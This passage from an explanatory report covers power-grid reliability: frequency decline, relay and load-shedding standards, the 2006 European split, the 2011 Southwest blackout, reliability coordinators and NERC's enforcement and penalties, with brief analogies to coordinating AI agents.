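- df/dt is the rate at which frequency changes, in hertz (cycles a second) per second.
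- P_lost is the lost generation, in megawatts.
- f₀ is the normal frequency, 60 Hz in North America and 50 Hz in Europe.
- H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the rotors' stored energy could supply the generators' full rated output.
- S is the combined rating of the generators still running, in megavolt-amperes (MVA).

The rotors store H × S of energy at normal speed. This energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so a 1% fall in speed releases about 2% of it, which is why the formula has a 2.

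If a system with a total generator rating (S) of 60,000 MVA, an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds and a nominal frequency (f₀) of 60 Hz loses 3,000 MW and nothing responds, its frequency falls at 0.375 Hz per second and reaches 59.5 Hz in about 1.3 seconds. If it loses 15,000 MW instead, frequency falls at 1.875 Hz per second and reaches 59.5 Hz in about 0.27 seconds. UCTE's *Load-Frequency Control* (2004) states that the system's total inertia and the speed of primary reserve both affect how far frequency moves.

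An operator can't read an alarm in 0.27 seconds, so the response has to be automatic. The companies also have to agree on it beforehand. A cut in demand anywhere helps the whole grid, so each company would prefer its neighbours to do the cutting, and they can't settle who cuts during the emergency. Manual cuts can work when frequency declines over minutes, as it did in Texas in February 2021.

Plants that connect through inverters generally add no inertia unless their owners program them to imitate it. If H in the example were 2 seconds instead of 4, frequency would fall twice as fast and would reach 59.5 Hz 0.13 seconds after the larger loss.

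### Relays that should ignore heavy load

After zone 3 relays spread the 2003 blackout by opening overloaded lines, NERC issued a recommendation that covered all lines at 230 kilovolts and above. Owners had until 30 September 2004 to check that their zone 3 relays would not trip on load in an extreme emergency, and NERC told them to reset, upgrade or replace any that would.

The recommendation later became a binding standard on relay loadability, meaning how much load a line can carry before its relay disconnects it. FERC approved the standard, PRC-023, on 18 March 2010 (FERC, 2020). Owners must set their relays to detect every fault without limiting the power a line can carry or hindering operators' efforts to protect the system.

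In the standard's basic test, the relay must not open the line at 150% of its highest seasonal rating with voltage at 85% of normal. The ratio of voltage to current is then:

0.85 / 1.5 = 57% of its value at rated current and normal voltage

When the Sammis-Star line tripped in 2003, the ratio was about 76%. A relay that met this test would probably have left the line in service. Operators would still have had to notice the overload and reduce the load, but they would have had minutes to do so.

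A relay set to ignore heavier loads may also be less able to detect distant faults, because the two can produce similar readings on a long line. PRC-023 therefore lets owners choose among several tests, and some owners need extra equipment to meet one of them.

Ride-through standards such as PRC-029 apply a similar principle to power plants, because if many plants disconnect at once, the shortfall may grow faster than the reserves can fill it.

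### Cutting off customers in stages

UFLS is the last automatic defence against a shortage of generation. Relays, mostly in local substations, measure frequency and disconnect a block of customers each time it falls to a set threshold. NERC filed the current national approach as standard PRC-006 in March 2011, and FERC approved it in May 2012, nearly nine years after the blackout. According to NERC (2012), FERC asked for changes only to one risk factor and one severity level.

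NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, the standard's fifth version, sets a test for the result and leaves the choice of stages to planning coordinators. Each coordinator identifies parts of the grid that might become islands and simulates a shortage in each one. The test covers imbalances of up to 25%, where:

imbalance = (load − generation) / load

An island with 60,000 MW of load and 45,000 MW of generation is at that limit. In the simulation, frequency must stay between a minimum and a maximum curve for 60 seconds, or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz. The ratio of voltage to frequency is also limited, because too high a ratio overheats the iron cores of generators and transformers. It may exceed 1.18 times normal for no more than two seconds in total, and 1.10 times normal for no more than 45 seconds in total.

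Coordinators must repeat the assessment at least every five years and draw up a correction plan if the design fails it. Coordinators whose areas could end up in the same island must coordinate their designs. After a real islanding event that triggers the relays, coordinators have a year to assess how the scheme performed.

Some regions add their own rules. SERC, the Regional Entity for the Southeast, requires gaps of 0.2 to 0.5 Hz between thresholds and allows none below 58.4 Hz. Relays must wait at least six cycles, or a tenth of a second, before they act, so that a momentary disturbance doesn't trigger them. SERC's planners have to simulate imbalances of 13%, 22% and 25%, because a scheme that works for a very large loss may cut off too many customers after a smaller one.

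A scheme with thresholds at 59.3, 58.9 and 58.5 Hz would fit those limits on gaps, lowest threshold and delay. The table shows what happens if each stage disconnects 10% of a 60,000 MW load and the system in the earlier example loses 15,000 MW. It leaves out reserves and the time circuit breakers take to open.

| Time after the loss | Frequency | Event | Balance afterwards | Frequency then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
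| 0 s | 60.00 Hz | Generation drops | 15,000 MW short | Falls at 1.875 Hz/s |
| 0.47 s | 59.11 Hz | 6,000 MW of customers disconnected | 9,000 MW short | Falls at 1.125 Hz/s |
| 0.76 s | 58.79 Hz | Another 6,000 MW disconnected | 3,000 MW short | Falls at 0.375 Hz/s |
| 1.63 s | 58.46 Hz | Another 6,000 MW disconnected | 3,000 MW over | Rises at 0.375 Hz/s |

Each stage slows the fall in frequency and gives the system more time before the next threshold. As frequency drops on a real grid, motors draw less power and reserves start to arrive, so the system might not need to shed the last block. Smaller blocks would match the loss more closely, but the scheme would need more of them, and frequency might fall too far before it had shed enough load.

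### Islands and restart

When a grid breaks up into separate sections, called islands, it does better if supply and demand roughly balance in each one. Some grids have relay schemes that cut connections at chosen points when they detect severe trouble, and PRC-006 requires coordinators to include the resulting islands in their studies. The studies must also cover islands that past events or simulations suggest could form, and the whole region or interconnection as a single island.

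Planners can't foresee every break in a grid. UCTE's investigators concluded in 2007 that the next split of the European grid would follow a different line, one that was hard to predict. An island that can't balance its own supply and demand may black out completely. The Italian regulator AEEG's *Report on the Events of September 28th, 2003* (2004) records that Italy separated from the rest of the continental grid that day and then had an almost complete blackout.

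Restarting is slow because most large power stations need outside electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls. Operators begin with a few "black-start" units, often hydroelectric plants or small gas turbines, that can start without it. They send power over a line from one of these to start a larger station, then reconnect customers in small blocks to keep demand matched to supply. NERC's restoration standards require transmission operators to have a plan for this and to test each black-start unit at least once every three years.

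Operators then join the islands. Before they close a line between two islands, the frequency, voltage and timing of the alternating current must nearly match on both sides. Otherwise a surge of power can trip the line again or damage generators.

### The European split of 4 November 2006

A German shipyard had asked E.ON Netz, a grid operator, to switch off a double 380-kilovolt line across the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass. E.ON Netz and its neighbours, RWE in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands, had checked the plan for 01:00 on 5 November. At about noon on 3 November, the shipyard asked to bring the switch-off forward by three hours. By then the market rules no longer allowed TenneT to reduce the next evening's cross-border trades. E.ON Netz provisionally agreed, but it didn't tell RWE and TenneT the new time until 19:00 on 4 November.

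Just before switching off the line at 21:38, E.ON Netz's staff judged from experience, without running the calculation, that the grid would still meet the N-1 rule. UCTE's later simulations showed that losing either of two other lines would have overloaded a third, Landesbergen-Wehrendorf, enough for its relay to open it. E.ON Netz's relay at one end of that line was set to trip at 3,000 amperes, but RWE's relay at the other end was set to trip at 2,100. RWE had sent its settings to E.ON Netz and mentioned them again by telephone that evening, but E.ON Netz's dispatchers did not take them into account.

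The current rose, and at 22:08 RWE asked for urgent action. Paying power stations to change their output would have taken at least 15 minutes. E.ON Netz's staff instead connected two busbars, the conductors that join lines inside a substation, and expected this to reduce the current by about 80 amperes. The connection increased the current by 67 amperes, and the line tripped two seconds later. Within another 16 seconds the continental grid had split into three islands.

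| Island | Generation before the split | Imbalance | Furthest frequency from 50 Hz | Main automatic response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 182,700 MW | 8,940 MW short | About 49 Hz | Relays disconnected customers and pumps |
| North-east | 62,300 MW | Over 10,000 MW surplus | About 51.4 Hz | Wind turbines disconnected and other plants cut output |
| South-east | 29,100 MW | About 770 MW short | About 49.7 Hz | Reserves responded, with no customers cut off |

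In the western island, frequency fell by about 1 Hz in eight seconds, at up to 0.15 Hz per second. With H at 4 seconds and S equal to the output of the running generators, the formula predicts about 0.3 Hz per second. The prediction is probably too high partly because generators running below full output are rated for more than they produce, and because customers' motors add inertia. The formula gives a quick estimate, but planners need a full simulation to set relays.

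Primary reserve in the west was about 2,050 MW, less than a quarter of the shortage. The relays had to disconnect far more load than the original shortage because another 10,900 MW of generation tripped as frequency and voltage fell. Much of this generation came from wind turbines and small heat-and-power plants on local networks. They usually had to stay connected only down to 49.5 Hz, while most countries began cutting off customers near 49 Hz, so these generators generally disconnected first.

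In the end, about 17,000 MW of customer demand and 1,600 MW of pumps at storage plants were cut off. Simple subtraction suggests that cutting off about 5,300 MW of customer demand would have been enough if no generator had tripped, although relays that work in fixed stages can't match a shortage that exactly.

Portugal, far from the fault, disconnected 19% of its load, while the Netherlands, next to the fault, disconnected 3%. Countries had chosen different frequency thresholds for disconnecting load and different amounts to disconnect, and Switzerland was still introducing its scheme. Their relays also differed in accuracy by up to 0.15 Hz, which mattered because frequency stopped falling so close to 49 Hz. UCTE did not consider these differences necessarily harmful to the system. That is a reasonable engineering judgment, since the total cut was large enough, but it leaves open whether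 Portuguese customers should have lost so much of their supply because of a German switching error.

In the north-eastern island, by contrast, frequency was too high. About 6,200 MW of wind generation disconnected at once, which helped, but within minutes the turbines began reconnecting automatically, before frequency had returned to normal. Polish and Czech operators had to cut their own plants' output to compensate. The resulting flows loaded one Polish line to 120% of its limit and a Czech line to 140%, and the island came close to splitting again.

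Local distribution companies in the west made recovery harder by reconnecting customers while frequency was still low, some without consulting the grid operator. National rules sometimes allowed this. Operators tried and failed seven times to join the western and north-eastern islands, in several cases when the islands' frequencies were about 0.3 Hz apart. They succeeded at 22:47 on a shorter line, with a difference of about 0.18 Hz. All three islands were reconnected 38 minutes after the split, and supply was back to normal across Europe in under two hours. More than 15 million households had lost power.

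UCTE argued that the fast recovery justified leaving decisions to each operator, because central coordination would have taken longer and the north-east might have split again in the meantime. That seems plausible for the reconnection. But the operators were assessing themselves, since UCTE's member companies supplied the investigators and the data, and nobody audited what they provided. In the same report, UCTE blamed poor coordination for the split and recommended a common plan for emergencies. Europe's energy regulators set up a separate inquiry within days through their joint group, ERGEG.

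The German rule that favoured free measures over paid ones may also have contributed. It gave dispatchers a reason to delay paying power stations, and by the time the need was obvious, only a free switching measure was fast enough. But E.ON Netz saw no immediate need for paid measures until 22:07, so a different rule might not have changed its decision.

### Where the defences go wrong

Load shedding works only if disconnecting a feeder, a line that serves a group of local customers, reduces demand on the grid. Rooftop solar can shrink or reverse that reduction. If the homes on a feeder use 10 MW and their panels produce 8 MW, disconnecting it relieves the grid of only 2 MW. If the panels produce 12 MW, the feeder is exporting power, and disconnecting it makes the shortage 2 MW worse. A scheme that works at night may fail on a sunny afternoon. Distribution companies can install relays that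 don't disconnect a feeder while it is exporting, or keep updating the list of feeders to disconnect. A design check every five years is too infrequent to show how much load each feeder carries at a given hour.

Badly coordinated settings are harder to find, because each one may be reasonable for the equipment it protects. In 2006 it made sense for the owner of a small wind turbine to disconnect it at 49.5 Hz, and for a grid operator to wait until 49 Hz before cutting off customers. Together the two settings increased the number of people who lost power. PRC-006 partly addresses this by requiring planners to include generators that would disconnect too early in their simulations. However, the requirement covers only units above 20 MVA and plants above 75 MVA that connect to the bulk electric system, so a scheme could pass even if the planner left a large amount of small local generation out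 of the model.

Automatic limits on AI agents could conflict in the same way. If one company blocks a partner's agents at a traffic level the partner considers normal, a busy hour could cut off a service and send its users to another service. The companies would need to exchange their limits and test them together. RWE's experience suggests that the people on duty also need to see the other company's limits in the tools they use.

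Shedding too much load can also bring down an island. The surplus generation raises frequency, and some generators disconnect to avoid running too fast, which can turn the surplus back into a shortage. Lightly loaded lines also raise voltage. PRC-006 therefore requires transmission owners, where the regional scheme calls for it, to switch lines and voltage-control equipment automatically after load is shed.

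Frequency relays also can't detect a local voltage collapse. A region may have enough generation but too little transmission capacity to bring power to one city, or too little equipment there to support the voltage. Frequency then stays close to normal while voltage in the city falls, as it did around Cleveland in 2003. Under-voltage load shedding is designed for this case and disconnects customers when local voltage stays low. Its relays usually wait several seconds, because any nearby short circuit also lowers voltage briefly. That wait may be too long during a fast collapse. Load shedding also doesn't help when voltage is too high, as it was at the start of the 2025 Iberian blackout, because disconnecting customers tends to raise it further.

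## Giving orders in real time

Relays act within seconds, but many grid problems develop slowly enough for people to stop them. NERC writes the rules for those people and can penalise their companies afterwards, but it doesn't run the grid. In an emergency, the reliability coordinator has the most authority. It monitors a wide area and can order the other operators there to act.

### Who can order whom

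FERC ranks transmission operators and balancing authorities just below the coordinator. Each can give the other orders on matters within its own job, and both can give orders to power stations and local distribution companies.

| Role | Job | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability coordinator | Watches a wide area and keeps trouble from spreading between companies | 16 in the United States and Canada, plus Alberta's |
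| Transmission operator | Runs the lines and substations in its own area | About 174 in the United States |
| Balancing authority | Matches supply and demand in its own area | About 101 in the United States |
| Generator operator | Runs power stations | About 1,054 in the United States |
| Distribution provider | Delivers power to customers, and disconnects them when ordered | About 381 in the United States |

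NERC's *Reliability Coordinators* (2022) lists 16 coordinators. The list was still on NERC's website in November 2025, so the number in 2026 is probably the same or close to it. Eight run wholesale power markets, including PJM, MISO and ERCOT. Six are utilities, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority and Hydro-Québec's transmission arm, and the other two serve groups of utilities in Florida and the Carolinas. FERC counts 13 coordinators in the East, one in Texas and two in the West, where British Columbia and Alberta also have their own.

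### What a coordinator can demand

Companies must supply whatever data the coordinator for their area decides it needs. According to FERC, NERC has asked it to approve new versions of the two standards on this data, IRO-010 and TOP-003, and a definition of "distributed energy resource". The term covers small plants on local networks, which coordinators often can't monitor.

The coordinator runs the data through a state estimator and a contingency program, which tests possible equipment losses. These tools were not fully working at MISO before the 2003 blackout. Coordinators and transmission operators must ensure that someone assesses the grid this way at least every 30 minutes.

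Coordinators compare the results of their assessments with operating limits. Most limits protect particular equipment or a local area. If exceeding a limit could start a cascade or split the grid, NERC calls it an interconnection reliability operating limit (IROL). The grid may exceed each IROL only for a set time, never more than 30 minutes, and the coordinator must act or order others to act within that time. Because the rules require an assessment only every 30 minutes, a coordinator that did no more than required could discover a breach just as the time to fix it ran out.

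A coordinator can order a power station to change its output, or order a transmission operator to switch a line or disconnect customers. NERC's definition of an "operating instruction" covers only commands, so discussing options doesn't create a duty to act. Under standard IRO-001, the recipient must comply unless the action is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. A company that can't comply has to tell the coordinator. Cost is not an exception, so a plant's owner can't refuse to cut output because it would lose a profitable sale.

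The people who give these orders must hold a NERC certificate, earned by exam and renewed every three years. FERC's conduct rules also separate a utility's transmission staff from the colleagues who sell its power, so that the sellers can't influence them or get inside information. An early version of IRO-001 required coordinators to put the reliability of the interconnection before the interests of any other entity.

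### One order from start to finish

Suppose that at 14:00 a coordinator's software finds that the loss of one line would overload another by 100 MW. This breaches an IROL with a 30-minute limit. The coordinator checks the data with the transmission operator and works out how large a change each possible remedy would require:

change needed = overload / relief per megawatt changed

Suppose the line's load must fall by 100 MW by 14:30. If moving 1 MW of generation from one plant to another would relieve the line by 0.4 MW, the plants must shift 250 MW. At 10 MW a minute this takes 25 minutes, so they have to start by 14:05. Disconnecting customers in the city that the line serves might give 0.8 MW of relief per megawatt disconnected, so 125 MW would be enough. If the local company can do that in five minutes, the order can wait until 14:25.

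At 14:03 the coordinator telephones the balancing authority and orders the shift in generation. The person who answers repeats the order, and the coordinator confirms that the repetition is correct or gives the order again. NERC requires this exchange for spoken, one-to-one orders in an emergency. The balancing authority then instructs the plants.

By 14:15 the plants should have shifted about 100 MW. If they have shifted only 40 MW, they won't finish in time, and the coordinator must order the transmission operator to disconnect enough customers to make up the difference. A new assessment then shows whether the line is back within its limit.

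All of this depends on knowing the right limit and how much time there is. In September 2011, nobody in the Southwest knew either.

### 8 September 2011

At 15:27:39 a major line from Arizona towards San Diego tripped after a technician for its operator, Arizona Public Service, skipped a step while isolating equipment. Most of its power shifted to Path 44, five lines that enter San Diego from the north. Southern California Edison, the utility at the northern end, had an automatic scheme that would cut San Diego off if the current on Path 44 stayed above 8,000 amperes. The scheme had never operated, and nobody had studied how it would affect neighbouring systems. FERC and NERC (2012) reconstructed what followed.

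| Time | Event | Current on Path 44 afterwards, in amperes |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | The Arizona line trips | 5,900 |
| 15:28:16 | Two overloaded transformers in the Coachella Valley begin to trip, less than a second apart | 6,600 |
| 15:32:10 | A third transformer, Ramon, trips | About 7,200, after a peak of 7,800 |
| 15:35:40 | Transformers around Yuma begin to trip | 7,400, then 7,800 |
| 15:37:55 | A line serving the Imperial Valley trips | 8,400 |
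| 15:37:58 | A protection scheme shuts down 432 MW of generation in Mexico | 9,500 |
| 15:38:02 | The same scheme opens the line between San Diego and the Imperial Valley | 8,700 |
| 15:38:21 | Edison's scheme cuts San Diego off from the north | None |

San Diego and the areas still connected to it in Arizona and Mexico lost power within 17 seconds, although automatic load shedding had disconnected up to three-quarters of San Diego's demand.

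The first warning had come 44 minutes before the Arizona line tripped. A contingency program at the Imperial Irrigation District, the utility that owned the Coachella Valley transformers, showed that losing one transformer would overload the other enough to trip it. The program had no audible alarm, and the operator wasn't looking at the right display. When the Arizona line failed, the district saw its transformers overload but couldn't see the cause.

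California ISO, which runs the state's wholesale market and most of its high-voltage grid, couldn't see that the transformers had tripped. It knew that Path 44 was above its normal rating and believed it had 30 minutes to correct this. At 15:35 and 15:36 it ordered small power stations around San Diego to start, but they needed 10 to 20 minutes to come online.

The Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC) coordinated the whole Western Interconnection. Its operator promptly called Arizona Public Service, which said it could restore the line within minutes. This was wrong, because the alternating current at the two ends had moved too far out of step to reconnect. Arizona Public Service's state estimator and contingency program were not working. WECC waited for the line to return and gave no orders during the 11 minutes.

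WECC did have a wide view. It was the only organisation outside the irrigation district that saw the transformers trip, but its operator was concentrating on the Arizona line. It also had no alarm for the 8,000-ampere threshold and was monitoring Path 44 against its ordinary rating instead. More data would have helped the other operators, but WECC mainly needed to know which of its readings mattered.

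San Diego Gas & Electric estimated that it could have disconnected about 240 MW of customers in two to two and a half minutes. Nobody told it to. By simple proportion, since 8,000 amperes was about 3,100 MW, that would have lowered the current by roughly 620 amperes. After the last line opened at 15:38:02, Path 44 would still have carried:

8,700 − 620 = 8,080 amperes

One block of that size would therefore probably have fallen just short, and a slightly larger one might have kept San Diego connected. To finish the cut before the current passed 8,000, the utility would have needed the order by about 15:35, when the current was 7,200 and no operator knew that the city was close to separation. FERC and NERC concluded that after 15:37:55 it was too late for anyone to act, but that a formal procedure and training on the threshold might have led to earlier cuts.

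They recommended that neighbouring operators share more real-time data, improve their monitoring tools and study how automatic schemes interact. They also told WECC to consider whether Path 44 and the Arizona line needed IROLs.

### Peak Reliability

WECC was also the Regional Entity for the West, so it enforced NERC's standards in the same region where it had to obey them as coordinator. It kept its enforcement and coordination staffs apart but was still responsible for both. In July 2012 NERC's president wrote to WECC about eight broader concerns arising from the blackout, according to WECC's *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response*. In September 2012 WECC's board took its first step towards splitting the organisation. Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's publication, described this step as an answer to WECC's critics.

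FERC gave the split final approval in February 2014 (FERC, 2014). A new company, Peak Reliability, became the coordinator, and WECC kept the enforcement work. Peak owned no power stations or lines and ran no market.

Peak's funding was less secure. FERC (2013) agreed to let Peak draw on the compulsory charges that pay for NERC, on condition that it acted as WECC's delegate. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, argued that section 215 didn't allow this. FERC rejected the argument in April 2014, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman, but the institute had already gone to court over an earlier order. In June 2016 FERC ended the delegation at the request of WECC and Peak, and withdrew all or part of its earlier orders on the funding, according to Balch & Bingham's *FERC Grants Motion to Terminate RC IA Agreement Between WECC and Peak* (2016). Peak then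 relied on funding agreements with the companies it served.

Those companies could leave Peak. In late 2017 Peak and a subsidiary of PJM began exploring a Western power market that would have competed with California ISO's. In January 2018 California ISO gave notice that it would withdraw from Peak and offer coordination itself at a lower price. In July Peak announced that it would close at the end of 2019.

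Its area went to several successors in stages. According to RTO Insider's *CAISO's RC West Earns NERC Certification*, California ISO's new service, RC West, was due to start on 1 July 2019 with California and parts of Mexico. It later took on most of the rest of the West. BC Hydro became the coordinator for British Columbia. Southwest Power Pool (SPP), a grid operator based in Arkansas, could start on 3 December. About two dozen industry representatives first inspected its operation on site, according to RTO Insider's *Certification Team Checks SPP's Western RC Function*.

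### One coordinator or several

A single coordinator can use one model of the whole interconnection and make decisions without delays at boundaries between coordinators. The 2003 blackout supports this arrangement, because MISO and PJM had no joint procedure for trouble near their common boundary. But the West had a single coordinator, WECC, in 2011. It oversaw 37 balancing authorities and 53 transmission operators, and its staff were monitoring flows in northern California just before the Arizona line tripped.

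If several coordinators share an interconnection, each can know its smaller area better, and a computer failure at one doesn't leave the whole interconnection unmonitored. They need firm rules for their boundaries. NERC requires neighbours to exchange data and coordinate their plans, and if two coordinators have different figures for the same IROL, both must use the stricter one. Such rules seem to matter more than the number of coordinators, provided each can monitor the grid well past its own boundary. Texas can manage with one coordinator because a single grid operator already runs most of its interconnection. The East is much larger, and a single control room there might struggle to give local problems enough attention.

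The division of the West also created a risk that companies would shop around for a lenient coordinator. NERC's standards limit how lenient a coordinator can be, and a company can't change coordinators quickly enough to escape an order. But a coordinator that worries about losing customers may hesitate to demand an expensive precaution. A coordinator for AI agents would face the same pressure if it depended on fees from companies that were free to leave.

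### Markets, owners and independence

A market operator already has price offers from power stations and a way to pay those it redispatches, so it can often act faster than a coordinator that has to go through another organisation. It may also be tempted to wait for the market to solve a problem before intervening. A utility knows its equipment well, but the right order may shut down its own plant or cut off its own customers. Peak had neither conflict while it was only a coordinator, but it had no other business to support it when a large customer left.

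The 2003 and 2011 blackouts give little evidence that commercial bias is the main danger. WECC had no plants or market to protect in 2011, yet it gave no orders. MISO's failures in 2003 came mostly from poor data, faulty tools and weak authority. On that evidence, better alarms, tested limits and practice in ordering load shedding would do more good than moving every coordinator into a separate company. The case for separating the coordinator from the enforcer is stronger, because otherwise WECC would have kept enforcing the rules in a region where its own control room could be at fault.

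## Checking compliance and imposing penalties

Since WECC gave up its control room, it has had the same main job as the other five Regional Entities. All six check whether companies follow NERC's standards, make them correct their mistakes and propose penalties. FERC can also investigate a company and fine it directly.

### The path of a violation

A case usually begins when a company reports its own mistake or a Regional Entity's auditors find one. NERC's rules require an audit at least every three years for reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators. For other companies, the Regional Entity decides when and what to audit by considering how much harm the company could do to the grid and how good its internal controls are. A case that ends in a penalty goes through these steps:

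1. The Regional Entity establishes what happened, how long it lasted and which requirement the company broke.
2. It rates the risk to the grid as minimal, moderate or serious. Unlike a requirement's fixed risk factor, this rating depends on the circumstances.
3. The company fixes the problem and takes steps to keep it from happening again, and the Regional Entity checks the work.
4. The company and the Regional Entity negotiate a settlement. A company that disputes the case can ask for a hearing instead.
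5. NERC reviews the outcome and files a notice of penalty with FERC.
6. FERC and the company have 30 days to start a review. If neither does, the penalty stands.

Those accused of violations rarely ask for a hearing. First and Faugust found that only 44 of the 1,025 violations (about 4%) that NERC filed in public spreadsheets between 2011 and 2020 lacked a settlement. FERC has re-examined the facts of a case from scratch only once, in 2015, when it upheld a $52,000 penalty.

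### Setting the amount

Section 215 requires a penalty to bear "a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation" and to reflect the company's efforts to fix it promptly. In 2006 FERC capped penalties at $1,000,000 per violation per day. Inflation adjustments had raised the cap to $1,584,648 by 2025, so a 100-day violation could in theory bring a penalty of $158 million.

Actual penalties are far smaller. NERC's guidelines start with the risk factor and severity level of the requirement that the company broke. In the original table, the lowest ratings gave a range of $1,000 to $3,000, and the highest gave $20,000 to $1,000,000. The Regional Entity then adjusts the figure for the company's record and conduct. The compliance consultancy Certrec published SERC's reasoning in the case of a company called CoEn:

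| Factor | What SERC found | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier violations | The fix for an earlier violation, which included a new data check, had failed to catch or prevent this one | Raised it |
| Internal compliance programme | Nothing that counted for or against CoEn | None |
| Cooperation | CoEn volunteered timely and detailed information throughout | Lowered it |
| Discovery | CoEn reported the violation itself | NERC's guidelines allow credit for this |

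SERC treated CoEn's failed fix as a reason for a higher penalty, even though the company had been open about the new violation. That seems right, because a company that only had to promise improvements after each violation would have little reason to make them work. But the guidelines leave the size of most adjustments to the Regional Entity's judgement, so two regions could set different penalties for the same findings.

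### From full case files to spreadsheets

When FERC wrote its first enforcement rules in 2006, some companies suggested that they be required to report only violations that materially affected reliability. FERC refused because it thought that labelling some violations less significant would send the wrong signal. Regional Entities therefore documented every violation in the same way. Even a minimal-risk case with no penalty needed a settlement agreement, a second document repeating the agreement's terms, the original report or audit finding, a plan for the fix, and proof that the company had carried out the plan.

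In 2008 FERC increased the workload by deciding to examine settlements as closely as contested cases. Companies and auditors reported over 1,200 violations that year, far more than the staff could process. Serious cases waited behind trivial ones, and companies that had already fixed a problem didn't know what penalty they would owe.

NERC tried to clear much of the backlog with a single filing in October 2009. It covered 564 violations by 140 companies, which NERC described as older and relatively minor. NERC proposed no fine for 541 of them. The other 23 involved eight companies and carried penalties of $1,000 to $15,000. The total was $91,000, or about $161 for each of the 564 violations. FERC accepted the filing the next month and said that the paperwork for a case should be proportional to its complexity and importance. In 2010 FERC compared minor cases to parking tickets and speeding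 tickets.

NERC's next attempt, a short "administrative citation", lasted from January to August 2011. NERC could use it only for requirements with a lower or medium risk factor, which excluded many cases where a company had broken an important rule in a harmless way. In September 2011 NERC introduced "find, fix, track and report", where eligibility depended on the risk the violation actually posed. The company fixed a minimal-risk problem, NERC recorded it in a spreadsheet, and the company paid no penalty. The first batch contained 117 cases.

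FERC approved the programme in March 2012, on condition that NERC published the cases, verified the fixes and made the regions apply the same criteria. In 2013 it extended the programme to some moderate-risk violations and let companies qualify before they had finished the fix, but it refused to drop the requirement that a senior officer attest to the fix. FERC also checks samples of these cases. McMillan reports in *NERC Annual Compliance Report Highlights* that FERC and NERC staff examined 32 of 173 cases for the 2023 review.

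In 2015 FERC approved an even lighter treatment, the "compliance exception", for minimal-risk violations that don't justify a formal enforcement action. It also approved self-logging, which lets a company with good controls keep a list of its minor violations instead of reporting each one. NERC had wanted to keep compliance exceptions private, but FERC made it publish them. FERC also required a formal review of a company's controls before the company could start self-logging.

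FERC has since refused to go much further. In 2017 it rejected proposals to stop publishing self-logged violations and to use compliance exceptions for some moderate risks. In 2022 it kept the fixed audit intervals for the most important operators and refused to replace monthly reports of compliance exceptions with occasional samples. It objected that the changes would "remove from [FERC's] review much of the ERO's enforcement". FERC had reason to be cautious, because in 2021 it had found that NERC had failed to complete its own audits of the Regional Entities.

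NERC reported that its violation backlog fell by nearly 50% in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). But the number of regulated companies is also rising. WECC had 480 US companies on its register in February 2026 and expected to add about 150 owners of smaller wind, solar and battery plants in May, according to its *Oversight Trends Update* (2026). That would expand the register by nearly a third, mostly with companies that had never had to follow NERC's standards.

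### The largest penalties

The largest known penalty for a reliability violation followed a blackout in Florida on 26 February 2008. An engineer at Florida Power & Light had disabled the second level of protection on some equipment without telling the dispatcher, and neither the system operator nor the reliability coordinator knew that any protection was off. In 2009 the company agreed to a $25 million settlement with FERC and NERC. The 2011 Southwest blackout also led to large settlements, including one with WECC, the region's reliability coordinator at the time.

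| Company and year of settlement | Reason | Total | Part the company could spend on reliability work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida Power & Light, 2009 | 2008 Florida blackout | $25 million | $5 million |
| WECC, 2015 | 2011 Southwest blackout | $16 million | $13 million |
| Imperial Irrigation District, 2014 | 2011 Southwest blackout | $12 million | $9 million |
| Duke Energy, as identified in news reports, 2019 | 127 cybersecurity violations | $10 million | None |

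The totals overstate what some of these companies paid in fines. WECC and the irrigation district each paid $3 million in cash and agreed to spend the rest of the penalty on improvements beyond those needed to fix their violations. This spending may do more for the grid than a payment to the Treasury, but it is a weaker punishment if the company would have made some of the improvements anyway.

Most penalties are much smaller. Georgia Power agreed to pay $175,000, about 11% of the maximum for one violation on one day, in a settlement with SERC that FERC approved in early 2026 (RTO Insider's *PRC-023-6*). Penalties for similar failures can also vary widely. AECI was ordered to pay $42,000 under a requirement that a company's equipment ratings match its own method for calculating them (Certrec's *Associated Electric Cooperative, Inc. (AECI) Ordered to Pay $42,000*). Virginia Electric and Power's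 generation business was fined $130,000 under the same requirement. PacifiCorp settled a related case with FERC for $4.4 million, after FERC had originally proposed a $42 million penalty.

### Keeping violators' names secret

NERC normally names the company in a notice of penalty. FERC's 2006 rule made an exception where publicity could endanger the grid's security, and for years NERC used this exception to withhold companies' names in cybersecurity cases. The practice became the subject of a public dispute after a $10 million penalty in 2019. NERC published a long account of the violations, 13 of which it rated as serious risks, but called the violator only an "unidentified registered entity". Reporters soon identified it as Duke Energy, and the consumer group Public Citizen asked FERC to release the name officially.

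Critics argued that customers, investors and state regulators needed to know which utilities had neglected security. For example, state regulators decide which costs a utility may charge to its customers, and its security record could affect that decision. Utilities and NERC replied that naming a violator gives attackers a target, and that publishing details of the violation could show them where to look for weaknesses.

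In August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed a compromise in which NERC would publish the violator's name, the standard it broke and the penalty, but keep the technical details secret. In September 2020 they abandoned the idea in favor of nearly complete secrecy because they had concluded that partial disclosure was still too risky. Under the new policy, NERC files cybersecurity cases confidentially and no longer publishes even versions with the violator's name removed.

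Secrecy now covers NERC's enforcement of cybersecurity standards, the busiest part of its enforcement work. RTO Insider found that five of these standards accounted for more than 800 reported violations in 2025. The most frequently violated of the other standards was PRC-005, on the maintenance of protective relays and related equipment, with 89. Outsiders can see such totals but can't check whether NERC treats similar companies alike or whether the same ones keep breaking the rules. Because of this secrecy, the $10 million penalty is only the largest cybersecurity penalty that is publicly known.

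FERC publishes some general findings. Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* summarises a round of confidential audits in which most of the companies' security procedures met the requirements, though some possible violations and risks remained. Such reports help other companies improve their security, but they don't hold anyone publicly accountable. Publishing a company's name and penalty a year or two after it has fixed the problem would be a better compromise. An attacker would learn little about the company's current defences, though old equipment that is hard to repair would need an exception.

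### Too lenient or too much paperwork

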